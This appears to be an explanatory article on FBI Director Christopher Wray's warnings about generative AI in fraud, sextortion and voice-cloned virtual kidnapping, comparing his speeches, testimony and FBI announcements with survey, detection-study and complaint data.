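# Christopher Wray's warnings about AI in fraud, extortion and sextortion

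## What did Wray say about AI and crime?

Christopher Wray was director of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from August 2017 to January 2025. In a series of speeches in 2023 and 2024, he warned that criminals had begun to use generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in examples. Some of his remarks concerned spies and elections, and the rest concerned fraud, extortion and sextortion, which means threatening to share real or fake sexual images of a person to obtain money, more images or other compliance.

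Wray was a prosecutor before he led the FBI. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In Atlanta speech, FBI director defends bureau’s work* (2023), he joined the law firm King & Spalding in Atlanta in 1993 and later became an assistant US attorney in the city. He then moved to the Justice Department under George W. Bush, where he coordinated work against terrorism and espionage before taking over the criminal division. In *Remarks at FBI Director Christopher Wray’s Farewell Event*, Attorney General Garland also mentioned Wray's clerkship with a federal judge. President Donald Trump chose Wray for the FBI in 2017 after forcing out James Comey.

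The FBI also publishes warnings in its own name. Many of those about online crime are public service announcements (PSAs), short written notices that describe a scheme and how to avoid it. They come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects reports from the public. A PSA in June 2023 covered sextortion using deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to seem to show a real person. Another, in December 2024, covered AI in fraud. Wray also gave written testimony to Congress, and other FBI officials gave briefings and interviews. It is useful to keep these sources separate because they do not always agree.

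### The speeches, and a press call

Wray spoke about AI to a joint meeting of the Atlanta Press Club and the Commerce Club on 20 June 2023. Rough Draft Atlanta, a local news outlet, reported that the second half of the speech covered AI and the FBI's efforts against criminals who use it, with cybercrime getting most of the attention. Wray cited IC3 figures showing that losses from cybercrime had risen by nearly half in a year, from $6.9 billion to $10.3 billion. Those figures are almost useless as evidence about AI. They cover all kinds of online crime in 2022, and most of the increase had other causes, since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the general public to generative AI, only on 30 November of that year.

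Five weeks later, at the FBI Atlanta Cyber Threat Summit on 26 July, Wray spoke about China. He said AI was "perfectly suited" to let China profit from its past misconduct, according to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*. He reasoned that AI takes cutting-edge innovation to build and a great deal of data to train, and US officials accuse China of stealing both.

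Two days later, on Friday 28 July, a senior FBI official gave the detail about crime in a telephone briefing for reporters, on condition of anonymity. The official said criminals were "leveraging AI as a force multiplier", a military term for something that lets the same people do more. Fox News quoted the remark and listed the uses the official had in mind: malicious code, convincing phishing emails (deceptive messages meant to obtain money, passwords or access), insider trading and securities fraud, and attacks on AI systems themselves. Just below the quotation, Fox News ran a picture caption naming Wray, so a hurried reader could easily attribute the official's words to him. Wray later made a similar point in public, using a comparison to school sports.

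The official said that people with little technical experience could now use AI to write malicious code and carry out low-level attacks. According to The Record, the official said more capable criminals were using AI to write malware faster and deceive people more effectively, although it was "still imperfect at generating code". CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public* quotes an official on the call as saying that AI applied readily to traditional schemes, such as ransom requests involving family members, invented identities, attempts to get past banks' security measures, and fraud against the elderly. "That's where we've seen the largest part of the activity," the official added. This suggests that in mid-2023 the FBI was seeing AI used more for fairly ordinary fraud and extortion than for hacking.

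The official's only examples were fraudulent websites that criminals had filled with AI-generated content and infected with malware, some with more than a million followers. The Record noted that the official offered no specific cases to support the claims about malicious code and phishing, and that the bureau had not yet brought any AI-related case to court. Fox News reported that the official knew of no prosecutions over the fraudulent websites but called them "something that we're actively investigating".

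The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence against the warning. ChatGPT had been public for eight months, federal investigations often take longer than that, and phishing emails polished by a chatbot aren't marked as such. But without prosecutions, the warning was based on what investigators thought they were seeing, and nobody outside the bureau could check it.

Wray again gave few details about AI when he spoke in Washington on 18 September 2023 at mWISE, the annual conference of the security company Mandiant. Cybersecurity Dive (2023) reported the speech mainly as an appeal to companies to call the FBI when hackers break in. On AI, Wray said that criminals and hostile governments were "already exploiting that technology". He said it made deepfakes and malicious code easier to produce, and could help attackers build more powerful capabilities that were easier to scale. VOA's *FBI Echoes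 Warning on Danger of Artificial Intelligence* reported that he said this "without sharing specifics".

Wray gave the best-known version of the warning in January 2024, when he shared a stage with General Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, at a cybersecurity conference at Fordham University in New York. The Record's *FBI Director* reports that Wray said AI had let hackers write more legitimate-looking spear-phishing emails, which are phishing messages tailored to one target. FBI agents had also seen AI used in virtual kidnappings, where the caller demands a ransom for a person nobody has taken, and by people trying to hide their searches for bomb-making instructions. This was more detail than Wray had offered in September, but none of these examples came with a victim, a date or a sum of money.

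### From junior varsity to varsity

At Fordham, the journalist Mary Louise Kelly asked Wray how AI complicated the FBI's mission. He said that for the moment AI was most dangerous in taking "JV criminal actors or foreign actors and making them varsity level". He was more concerned about a day, "coming fast", when AI would be good enough to make "black belt adversaries" more effective too. The quotes are from an NPR transcript, KNKX's *How the U.S.'s top intel agencies are thinking about AI*.

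In American schools and colleges, the varsity is the first team, and the junior varsity, or JV, is the reserve team of younger or weaker players. Wray used these terms to say that AI was already making poor criminals competent and would soon make excellent ones better.

One reason to expect that order is that someone who writes clumsy English or cannot program gains a good deal from a tool that does either job passably, while an expert can already do both and at first only saves time. The expert gains a new ability only when the tool does some part of the work better than they can, which AI mostly could not do in January 2024. The two claims also call for different evidence. If AI helps beginners, there should be more offenders and better-made versions of familiar crimes, whereas help for experts should lead to attacks that nobody could manage before.

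The Record quoted Wray as saying "JV political actors", but NPR's transcript has "criminal" instead of "political". With "political", the remark would hardly be about crime. NPR warns that its transcripts are produced in a rush and that the audio is the authoritative version, but "criminal" is still much more likely to be correct. Kelly, who asked the question, broadcast the exchange herself, and "criminal actors or foreign actors" is a natural pair for an FBI director, whose agency pursues both. In The Record's report, Wray also talks about hackers and virtual kidnappers just before the disputed line.

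Wray repeated the warning, with slight changes, on 29 February 2024 at an intelligence and national security conference in McLean, Virginia. Defense One's *FBI* (2024) reports him saying that AI turns "mediocre bad guys" into intermediate ones. This is a smaller improvement than in his earlier comparison, from the reserves to the first team, and it may be a more accurate description of what a chatbot could do for a beginner at the time. He was also more precise about experts. The most sophisticated hackers were already using AI to work faster and on a larger scale, he said, and would soon find ways to become "even more elite". This was closer to what the anonymous official had told reporters seven months earlier, that skilled criminals were already benefiting from AI.

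By the summer, the comparison had become a standard line at the FBI. On 27 August 2024, Wray's chief of staff, Jonathan Lenzner, and the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, Bryan Vorndran, gave a live interview at FBI headquarters, published as Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview live from FBI Headquarters* (2024). In the transcript, Lenzner introduces the junior-to-varsity comparison as something "Director Wray often says" and describes the FBI as still "bracing for" the moment when AI makes the varsity players more capable too.

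Vorndran supplied what Wray's image leaves out, which is how AI helps an offender. He named three benefits:

- It saves labour, because it automates tasks. Vorndran was firmest about this one: "We have proven that."
- It makes fraud more believable. A criminal who does not know English can now have a model write a polished spear-phishing email.
- It improves concealment. Intruders can stay unnoticed inside a network for longer.

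The three items on the list support Wray's claim unevenly. Saving labour helps all criminals, including experts, and matches what Wray had said in February about speed and scale. Less skilled criminals gain most from more believable fraud, because they lacked the ability to write fluently. Concealment matters mainly to people skilled enough to have already broken in, so it bears on the claim about experts, but it is the only item for which Vorndran gave neither a mechanism nor an example. He said much more about cloned voices, fake video calls and sexual images of children, and described criminals' use of these as established fact. A year earlier, the bureau had spoken mostly in generalities.

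### China, and the FBI's own AI

Wray also talked a lot about China in these speeches. In the NPR broadcast from Fordham, he spent two sentences on criminals and several paragraphs on China, including the claim that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff 50 to 1 even if those staff worked only on China. In McLean he moved from mediocre criminals to protecting American AI companies, because "what we are really worried about is the Chinese government". He had connected AI with China before he began warning about crime. Fortune (2023) reported that in January of that year he described being impressed by what AI could do and then thinking, "Oh god, they can do that", with China in mind.

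Wray's "adversaries" and "actors" include both foreign governments and thieves, but given this emphasis, he probably thought of the "black belt" ones as mostly working for governments. His claim about beginners bears most directly on everyday fraud and extortion. However, Wray also told Congress that some states hire criminals and some state hackers commit crimes on the side, so governments and criminals can't be cleanly separated.

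He wanted the FBI to use AI as well. In September 2023 he said the bureau was working out how to do so "ethically and legally", but the FBI would not tell VOA whether it had already used AI. He gave a practical reason for using AI in McLean, where he said a single computer intrusion investigation can bring in terabytes of data, according to GovCIO Media's *FBI Intel Strategy Includes Using AI to Process Terabytes of Data*. Lenzner said in August 2024 that the bureau used AI for sorting information, biometrics and translation, and that AI had helped find and rescue a child held overseas. Lenzner's account, the more specific of the two, is hard to reconcile with the later statement by Wray's successor, Kash Patel, that AI "had no role at the Bureau" when he arrived, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026).

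### What Wray told Congress in writing

Wray's written testimony, which is drafted more carefully than an answer on a stage, differs from his spoken remarks. *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (Wray, 2023), given to the House Homeland Security Committee on 15 November 2023, two months after the mWISE speech, discusses cybercrime at length. It covers attacks on hospitals and schools, and ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's data until a ransom is paid. It also has a paragraph on sextortion. Neither passage mentions AI, although the FBI had published its PSA on deepfake sextortion in June.

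Wray told Congress that cybercrime had become more dangerous because criminals "can now more easily rent sophisticated capabilities", though individual criminals had not necessarily grown much more skilled. He was describing a criminal service industry in which some people build tools or steal passwords and others pay to use them. His example was Genesis Market, an online marketplace that the FBI and its partners took action against in April 2023. It offered data from more than 1.5 million compromised computers, including over 80 million account credentials, in a database that was easy to search, so buyers needed little skill.

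In *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, for the Senate Judiciary Committee, dated 5 December, Wray (2023) used nearly the same text on both crimes, again without mentioning AI. According to the committee's account of the questioning, however, its chairman, Richard Durbin, asked Wray what the FBI was doing about child sexual abuse material made with AI.

In spring 2024, Wray added AI to his testimony on crime, but only in the passage on sextortion. On 11 April, Wray (2024), in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, told a House appropriations subcommittee that AI had made sextortion "even easier to commit", because an offender could now create a sexual image of a child from innocent photographs on social media and no longer had to talk the child into sending one. The cybercrime section kept its sentence about renting and still did not mention AI. Wray was asking the subcommittee for 12 more positions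 and $7.0 million to strengthen the FBI's response to cyber incidents, so he could have used AI to support the request if he had thought it a strong argument. Wray (2024), in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, for the House Judiciary Committee, dated 24 July, kept both the sextortion passage and the sentence about renting.

Between December and April, the FBI revised the sextortion passage to include AI and explain what it changes for the offender. It did not do the same for hacking, even though Wray was telling audiences in New York and Virginia during those months that AI was making hackers better. The most likely explanation is that the bureau had better grounds for the claim about sextortion than for the one about cybercrime. The omission alone doesn't show that the FBI thought AI was unimportant to hacking, since agencies reuse testimony from one hearing to the next, as the matching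 paragraphs show.

The sentence about renting also makes Wray's best-known claim harder to test. Leasing ransomware and getting help from a chatbot can both let a beginner carry out attacks beyond their own skill, and the results can look much alike to the victim. A rise in such attacks therefore can't confirm the claim about AI unless somebody can show which tools the attackers used.

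## How does AI change sextortion?

Sextortion for money does not require AI. In October 2023 Wray told a conference of police chiefs about Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old from Michigan's Upper Peninsula who had killed himself the year before. *A teen's death in a small Michigan town* (Whitehurst, 2023) reports that DeMay thought he was chatting on Instagram with a girl about his age, who soon asked for explicit pictures. After he sent some, the person behind the account demanded money and threatened to send the pictures to his family and friends. When he could not pay, the person pushed him to kill himself.

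According to the FBI, that person was two brothers from Lagos, Nigeria, using a hacked account. They had researched DeMay's friends and family to strengthen their threat, and they tried to contact more than 100 other people in the same way. The brothers at first pleaded not guilty, but a US court later sent both to prison. AI played no part in the case as the FBI described it, and the pictures were real.

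A month later, Wray (2023) gave wider figures in *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*, telling Congress that in 2022 law enforcement received over 13,000 reports of children and teenagers being extorted in this way, with at least 12,600 victims and more than 20 suicides. The testimony did not mention AI, and these are not counts of AI cases. Fredly (2024) gives the same totals for reports and victims but assigns them to the 18 months from October 2021 to March 2023, which would mean about 8,700 reports a year. Fredly's more exact dates are probably right.

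### What a fake image adds

As Wray told Congress in April 2024, AI lets an offender make a sexual image from an ordinary photograph instead of persuading the victim to send one. Offenders can do this with open-source tools, according to Axios' *How AI is helping scammers target victims in "sextortion" schemes* (2023). Vorndran, the FBI's cyber chief, told Washington AI Network in August 2024 that criminals with a fake account and a photo of the victim's head "don't even have to go through the grooming phase", in which they win a victim's trust to obtain an image.

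Vorndran was right about what AI makes possible, but grooming was already brief in many of these crimes. In DeMay's case, the request for explicit pictures came early in the conversation. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by Thorn, a nonprofit that studies how technology affects child abuse, examined reports from 2020 to 2023 held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of online child sexual exploitation. It found that offenders sent almost identical threats to different victims, as if from a script. In Axios's *AI's darkest turn* (2025), an NCMEC official said that the blackmail of children became much faster in late 2023. Some of that speed may come from AI, but scripts and organised gangs would also make blackmail faster.

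Even before AI, offenders could threaten people who had sent them nothing. Only 31% of the reports in Thorn's study contained information about how the offender got the image. Of those, 82% showed signs that the victim had sent images in return for the offender's, and 11% involved a fake. Most of the fakes were pictures of somebody else. The offender would put a faceless nude next to a normal photo of the child and claim that the child had sent both. Thorn could not yet show that AI had increased sextortion. It also cautioned that some victims may say an image was faked because they expect to be judged less, so the 11% could be too high.

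AI makes this old bluff more convincing. A teenager can deny that a headless photo shows them, but a realistic picture with their own face in it is harder to explain away. AI also lets offenders threaten people who have never taken a naked picture of themselves. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) quotes a 13-year-old boy who felt safe because he had never taken one, so "no one would have one to threaten me with".

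### The FBI's warning of June 2023

In a public service announcement on 5 June 2023, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, the FBI said that "as of April 2023" it had observed "an uptick" in sextortion victims reporting fake images or videos. Offenders had made them from pictures on the victim's social media or elsewhere on the web, from material the victim had sent on request, or from video chats. Many victims had not known the images existed until somebody else told them.

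The offenders typically demanded money or gift cards and threatened to send the fake images to the victim's family or friends. Others used the fakes to demand real sexual images, which an offender would previously have needed to start the extortion. Once the victim has sent real images, they can no longer dismiss the material as fake.

Boys and girls tend to face different sextortion demands. eSafety's *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, a summary of a survey by Australian researchers, reports that 79% of boys who had experienced sextortion faced demands for money, compared with 34% of girls. Among the same group, 18% of boys and 60% of girls faced demands for more intimate material. These figures cover all sextortion, with or without AI.

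The FBI did not say how many AI cases it had seen, so an "uptick" could mean a few dozen more victims or several thousand. The pattern it reported in complaints was a reasonable basis for a warning but gives little indication of scale. The bureau mentioned sextortion again, briefly, in its December 2024 PSA on AI and fraud.

The FBI's advice in June 2023 was mostly about prevention. It urged people to think carefully before posting pictures, especially of children, to make their profiles and friend lists private, to search for their own and their children's names online, and to be wary of strangers who ask for images or video calls. It also warned that a familiar contact who behaves oddly may have lost control of the account, and that paying an offender does not guarantee the images will stay private.

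### Is a fake sexual image of a child illegal?

The FBI's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Created by Generative AI and Similar Online Tools* (29 March 2024) states that federal law bans the production, distribution, sale and possession of child sexual abuse material, including realistic computer-generated images. An offender who makes a fake sexual image of a real child has therefore committed a crime before sending any threat.

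The FBI gave two examples from November 2023. A court in North Carolina sentenced a child psychiatrist to 40 years in prison for sexually exploiting a minor and using a web-based AI application to turn photos of clothed children into abuse images. In Pittsburgh, a jury convicted a registered sex offender who possessed sexual images with the faces of child actors added. The FBI also mentioned teenagers who had used AI to make nude images of classmates. It did not describe extortion in any of these examples.

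The law is less settled for images of children who do not exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, and Congress later passed a narrower one. This uncertainty hardly matters for sextortion, because a threat to expose someone works only if the image looks like that person. The more serious gap in 2024 was in protection for adults, whom the laws against child abuse material do not cover.

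### Does the advice put the burden on victims?

One objection to the June 2023 PSA is that it asks potential victims to change their behaviour when they have done nothing wrong. Many could not have prevented the crime anyway. Posting less would not have protected the teenagers whose school dance photos the North Carolina psychiatrist used. Vorndran, who described the case, said the children did not even know that anybody had taken their pictures from a website.

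The advice could also make matters worse if a victim hears it as blame. Blackmailers rely on shame to keep people from seeking help. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), based on a survey of 1,003 people aged 9 to 17, found that one in five of those who had experienced a sexual interaction online told nobody. Thorn gives two figures, 22% and one in three, for the share who blame the victim when nude images leak. Either is high enough to explain why a child might stay silent.

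The objection is strong for photographs, since hardly anyone can keep every picture of their face off the internet. It is weaker for some other precautions, such as keeping a friends list private. That makes it harder for a blackmailer to work out whom to send the image to, and DeMay's blackmailers used that kind of information.

The FBI also told victims to save usernames, messages and images, and to report the crime to IC3, a local FBI office or NCMEC. It recommended Take It Down, a free NCMEC service that converts an image into a digital fingerprint, which participating platforms can use to find and remove copies. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, people made more than 130,000 submissions to the service in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. The service covers only images of people under 18, and platforms join voluntarily. The victim also needs a copy of the file,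 which is less of a problem when the blackmailer has sent the fake as part of the threat.

The FBI would have answered the objection better if it had told victims plainly that they were not at fault. Vorndran did advise parents in 2024 to make sure children knew they were not the ones in trouble. NCMEC (2026) says more directly that "the blackmailer is to blame, not the child", and urges children to get help before deciding whether to pay.

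The Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, became law on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones, or to threaten to do so to extort or coerce someone. Unlike the laws in the March 2024 announcement, it also protects adults. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

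The removal rule helps more once an image is public than while a blackmailer is still making threats. Thorn's 2024 study found that offenders who shared a victim's images often sent them privately to a few people, which a takedown request can't undo. The criminal penalties apply to the threat itself, but many offenders are in West Africa, where US authorities need local police to help arrest them. The FBI now has a dedicated form for reporting stolen or leaked images, with questions about whether the victim was under 18 and how the offender obtained the material.

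### How common is sextortion with AI?

The largest numbers in this debate come from NCMEC's CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI CSAM is CSAM* (2024) counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023. Axios reported a 1,325% rise in 2024, which works out at about 67,000 reports. NCMEC reported 1.5 million for 2025. Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC grew much more slowly, from 26,700 in 2023, according to NCJA's *Teen boys increasingly targeted in sextortion via social media*, to over 50,000 in 2025.

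| Year | Reports linked to generative AI | Reports of financial sextortion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | more than 26,700 |
| 2024 | about 67,000 | more than 36,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | more than 50,000 |

The middle column includes reports about AI training data as well as crimes committed with AI. NCMEC's full report for 2025 shows that more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI systems. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Fight the New Drug (2025), a campaign group, was therefore mistaken to present the more than 440,000 reports NCMEC announced for the first half of the year as a sign of how quickly people were weaponising AI.

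About 182,000 more reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. That is a serious problem, but the figure doesn't measure extortion, because an offender may make such images for private use or to trade, and a classmate may make them to humiliate someone. NCMEC does not say how many of the AI reports involved blackmail.

The right-hand column measures extortion but not the use of AI. It may also overstate the crime's growth, because NCMEC counts financial sextortion as online enticement, and reports in that category rose partly because the REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report it. In the typical 2025 case NCMEC describes, an offender with a fake account persuades a teenage boy to send a sexual image and immediately demands money. That description also fits DeMay's case. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States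 who have killed themselves after financial sextortion, but does not say how many of those cases involved AI.

Surveys come closer to answering the question because researchers can ask victims what the offender used. In autumn 2024, Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Sexual Extortion & Young People*. Of the 285 who had experienced sextortion as minors, 13% (about 37 people, or 3% of everyone surveyed) said the offender had used AI to make a deepfake nude of them. More victims, 23%, said the offender had used a picture of someone else and claimed it showed the victim. Thorn's figures cover all forms of sextortion, including threats by former partners and schoolmates, and only 22% of victims reported a demand for money.

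FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns* reports another Thorn finding, that one in 17 young people had been the target of a deepfake nude, about twice the share who reported being extorted with one.

In *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, Wolbers, Cubitt, Napier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,953 adolescents and found that 11.3% had experienced sextortion. Two in five of those victims, or between 4% and 5% of the whole sample, were extorted with digitally manipulated material. That share is not far from Thorn's 3%, and the Australian question was broader, since people can manipulate a picture without AI.

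NCMEC has received reports of criminals using AI-made abuse images to extort money from children and families, according to Jake Jansky's slides for the Wisconsin legislature. In Kentucky, a 16-year-old boy killed himself in February 2025. His parents said he had received an AI-made nude image of himself and a demand for $3,000.

Complaints to the FBI suggest a smaller role for AI than the surveys do. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. People in their twenties made about 22,000 of them, roughly twice as many as people under 20, so the crime is far from limited to children. The FBI does not say how many of the 75,000 involved AI. In the wider category of extortion, 1,764 of 89,129 complaints mentioned AI, or about 2%.

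That 2% is probably too low for sextortion. The category includes threats that don't involve sexual images, and IC3 depends on what people choose to write, while Thorn asked its respondents directly about AI. Victims of a fabricated image usually know it is fake, but they may not know or mention how the offender made it. The FBI has no comparable count for 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot show whether the increase it reported in June 2023 continued.

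## How does AI help fraudsters impersonate people?

Blackmailers who use AI for sextortion fake an image of the victim, while other criminals use it to impersonate someone the victim trusts, such as a relative, a boss or a government official. Virtual kidnapping is the simplest example. According to The Record, Wray said in January 2024 that FBI agents had seen criminals use AI in virtual kidnappings, but he did not explain how.

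Vorndran described a fake kidnapping scheme in his interview with Washington AI Network that August. A criminal clones a child's voice from four or five seconds of recorded speech and can then make it say anything. The criminal calls the parents, claims to have the child and threatens to injure the child unless they pay $50,000. The parents hear the cloned voice and take it as proof. The caller tries to keep them on the phone so that they can't reach the real child. Vorndran advised parents to "hang up and call the person they tell you they have".

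Virtual kidnapping predates voice cloning, and the official at the July 2023 briefing counted it among the traditional schemes. Without a cloned voice, the caller relies on the family mistaking a stranger's scream for the child's.

Vorndran's figure of a few seconds is plausible. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month. They used two recordings per person, probably about ten seconds of speech, since their clips averaged just over five seconds. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cheap clones made from little audio can sound about as human as real recordings. More audio may still help, since ElevenLabs suggests at least 30 minutes, according to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues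 (2026) in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* But a criminal who needs only a few frightened words over a phone line can manage with a rougher copy.

Vorndran's check works however good the voice clone is, but it can be hard to carry out. The child may be in class or asleep, and few parents will find it easy to hang up on someone who is threatening their child. A second person can make the call while the parent stays on the line.

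### The boss on the video call

Vorndran also described a deepfake of a bank's chief executive joining a Microsoft Teams or Zoom call and ordering a financial manager to transfer $2 million immediately. Criminals already sent such orders by email, which the FBI calls business email compromise. A wary employee could ask to see the boss on video before paying, but a deepfake defeats that precaution.

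Vorndran called this a proven use of AI but did not name a bank. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a case CNN reported in February 2024, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the chief financial officer. The worker's employer was Arup, a British engineering firm.

ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* reports that a Ferrari executive stopped an AI voice call by asking the caller a question. Criminals can copy a voice from public recordings, but they wouldn't know what two colleagues have said to each other in private.

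### The FBI's warning of December 2024

In the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a PSA published on 3 December, a few weeks before Wray left office, the bureau grouped criminals' uses of AI by medium:

- Text: foreign criminals translate their messages without the spelling and grammar mistakes that might warn an American victim. They also write fake investment websites and create large numbers of fictitious social media profiles.
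- Images: criminals make false driving licences and police or bank credentials, and photographs that persuade a victim an online contact is real.
- Audio: criminals imitate a relative in a crisis who needs money or a ransom. They also imitate account holders to get into bank accounts.
- Video: criminals hold live video chats as company executives or police officers, and send clips to "prove" that an online contact is a real person.

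Some banks recognise customers by voice, so a criminal using a cloned voice to get into an account may have to fool only the bank. Unlike the target of a virtual kidnapping, the customer has no chance to hang up and check. Tang and Groh (2026) argue in *VIPBench* that a conventional voice recognition system would probably accept clones, even some that a human listener would reject.

The FBI claimed that AI increases both the scale of fraud and its believability. Swindlers used to have to choose between sending one clumsy message to ten thousand people and spending weeks learning how to deceive one of them. AI reduces the effort of writing each message and corrects the mistakes, so the same swindler can send many convincing ones. The claim about scale fits investment and romance scams best. It fits virtual kidnapping less well, since the caller still needs a recording of the right child and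 has to keep the parents on the phone.

The FBI gave no count of cases or losses for any of these uses. Readers could learn what to look out for, but not how common fake police officers on video calls were.

### Is it better to listen closely or to call back?

The FBI advised families to agree on a secret word, and told anyone who received a suspicious call to hang up, look up the organisation's number and ring it. It also told people to look for distorted hands, unrealistic teeth and inaccurate shadows, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people should rely on the secret word and on calling back.

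Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was real and the other was an AI clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They mistook 39% of the clones for real people and 33% of the real people for AI. Longer clips made the second task easier, but a scammer faking a kidnapping can keep the clip short.

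In Tang and Groh's experiment, 1,290 people accepted a voice clone as the same speaker as the original in 59% of responses. They accepted two different real recordings of one person only 69% of the time, so the clones came within ten percentage points of real recordings.

Most responses in Tang and Groh's study came from listeners who could not name the speaker, whereas parents know their child's voice well. Knowing the voice may help people spot a clone, but they can still be fooled. Gohsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which about 100 people heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it correctly in only 37% of cases.

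Müller and Choong ran a larger test, an online game in which 1,768 people judged recordings from 138 speech systems as well as real voices. Players missed 29% of the fakes overall and 39% of those from commercial services, which criminals can easily buy. They also mistook 36% of the real voices for fakes, up from 27% in a similar study in 2021. A parent who listens for flaws may therefore dismiss a real child in trouble. The players had volunteered to listen for fakes and could replay each clip, so a parent surprised by a phone call would probably do worse.

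Tone seems to be an especially poor guide to whether a voice is AI-generated. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 scam-call clips to 22 people, who judged only 37.5% correctly. The listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same pauses and filler words into the human and AI versions, so those cues could easily mislead them. The sample is too small to show that people do worse than chance, and the voices were generic rather than cloned.

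Practice at spotting fake voices helps a little at best. Müller and Choong's players saw the correct answer after every clip. They got 67% right in their first five rounds, and those who played more than 15 reached 71%. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training did not improve listeners' judgements. Gohsen and colleagues found that a light memory task did not generally make their 30 participants worse at spotting cloned newsreaders, but such a task is hardly comparable to the stress of hearing your child beg for help.

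People are no better at spotting fake faces. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which participants did no better than chance at telling AI-made head shots from real ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition skills did better than 381 ordinary participants. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* suggests that even knowing a face may not help. However, that experiment used celebrities, and the researchers suspect that AI imitates the most famous faces best, so a relative's face may be harder to fake.

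None of these experiments tested a secret word or a call back. The argument for both is that they do not depend on how convincing the fake is. However, a family has to agree on the word in advance and remember it in a panic, and the number for the call back must not come from the caller.

### The warnings after Wray left

The FBI continued to advise people to listen closely after Wray left in January 2025. In a public service announcement on 15 May 2025, it told people to listen for differences between a known contact's voice and a cloned one, but acknowledged that the two "can sound nearly identical".

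That PSA was about people who had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of their targets were current or former officials. The impostors built trust, then sent a link that could give them access to the target's accounts. Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, reported that the FBI did not immediately say how many people had received the messages.

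The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published on 19 December, traces the campaign back to 2023, when Wray was still giving speeches about AI. Some impostors asked for a passport copy or a transfer to a foreign bank, and others asked for a code that would let them copy the victim's contact list. They also asked about trade and security policy, which suggests that some wanted information more than money.

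The FBI warned about virtual kidnapping again on 5 December 2025. *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who alter photos from social media and send them to a family as proof that they are holding someone. They usually text their demand, and sometimes make the photo disappear so that the family can't study it. The FBI advised taking a screenshot and trying to reach the person before considering payment. It also said fakes often lack the person's tattoos or scars. This is a better clue than a distorted hand, because the family may know about a scar that the criminal has never seen.

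Axios' *AI-generated kidnapping scams are coming, FBI warns* described these pictures as AI-generated. The FBI's PSA had called them altered, which can be done without AI, and never mentioned AI. But Axios was probably right that the FBI had AI in mind, since the bureau later listed the PSA as further reading in the AI chapter of its annual report.

In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating the bureau. They had made AI videos in which a senior FBI leader appeared to urge fraud victims to file complaints on a copy of the IC3 website. The fake form asked for contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost, which a criminal could use to defraud the same person again. The FBI advised people to type IC3's address into the browser themselves and to ignore anyone who claims to represent IC3 on social media, where it has no accounts.

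### How much money do people lose?

The FBI published its first figures for AI-related losses in its annual IC3 report for 2025, which KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) covered on 7 April. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, 2.2% of the 1,008,597 it received that year. The people who filed them reported losses of $893 million, 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

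| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

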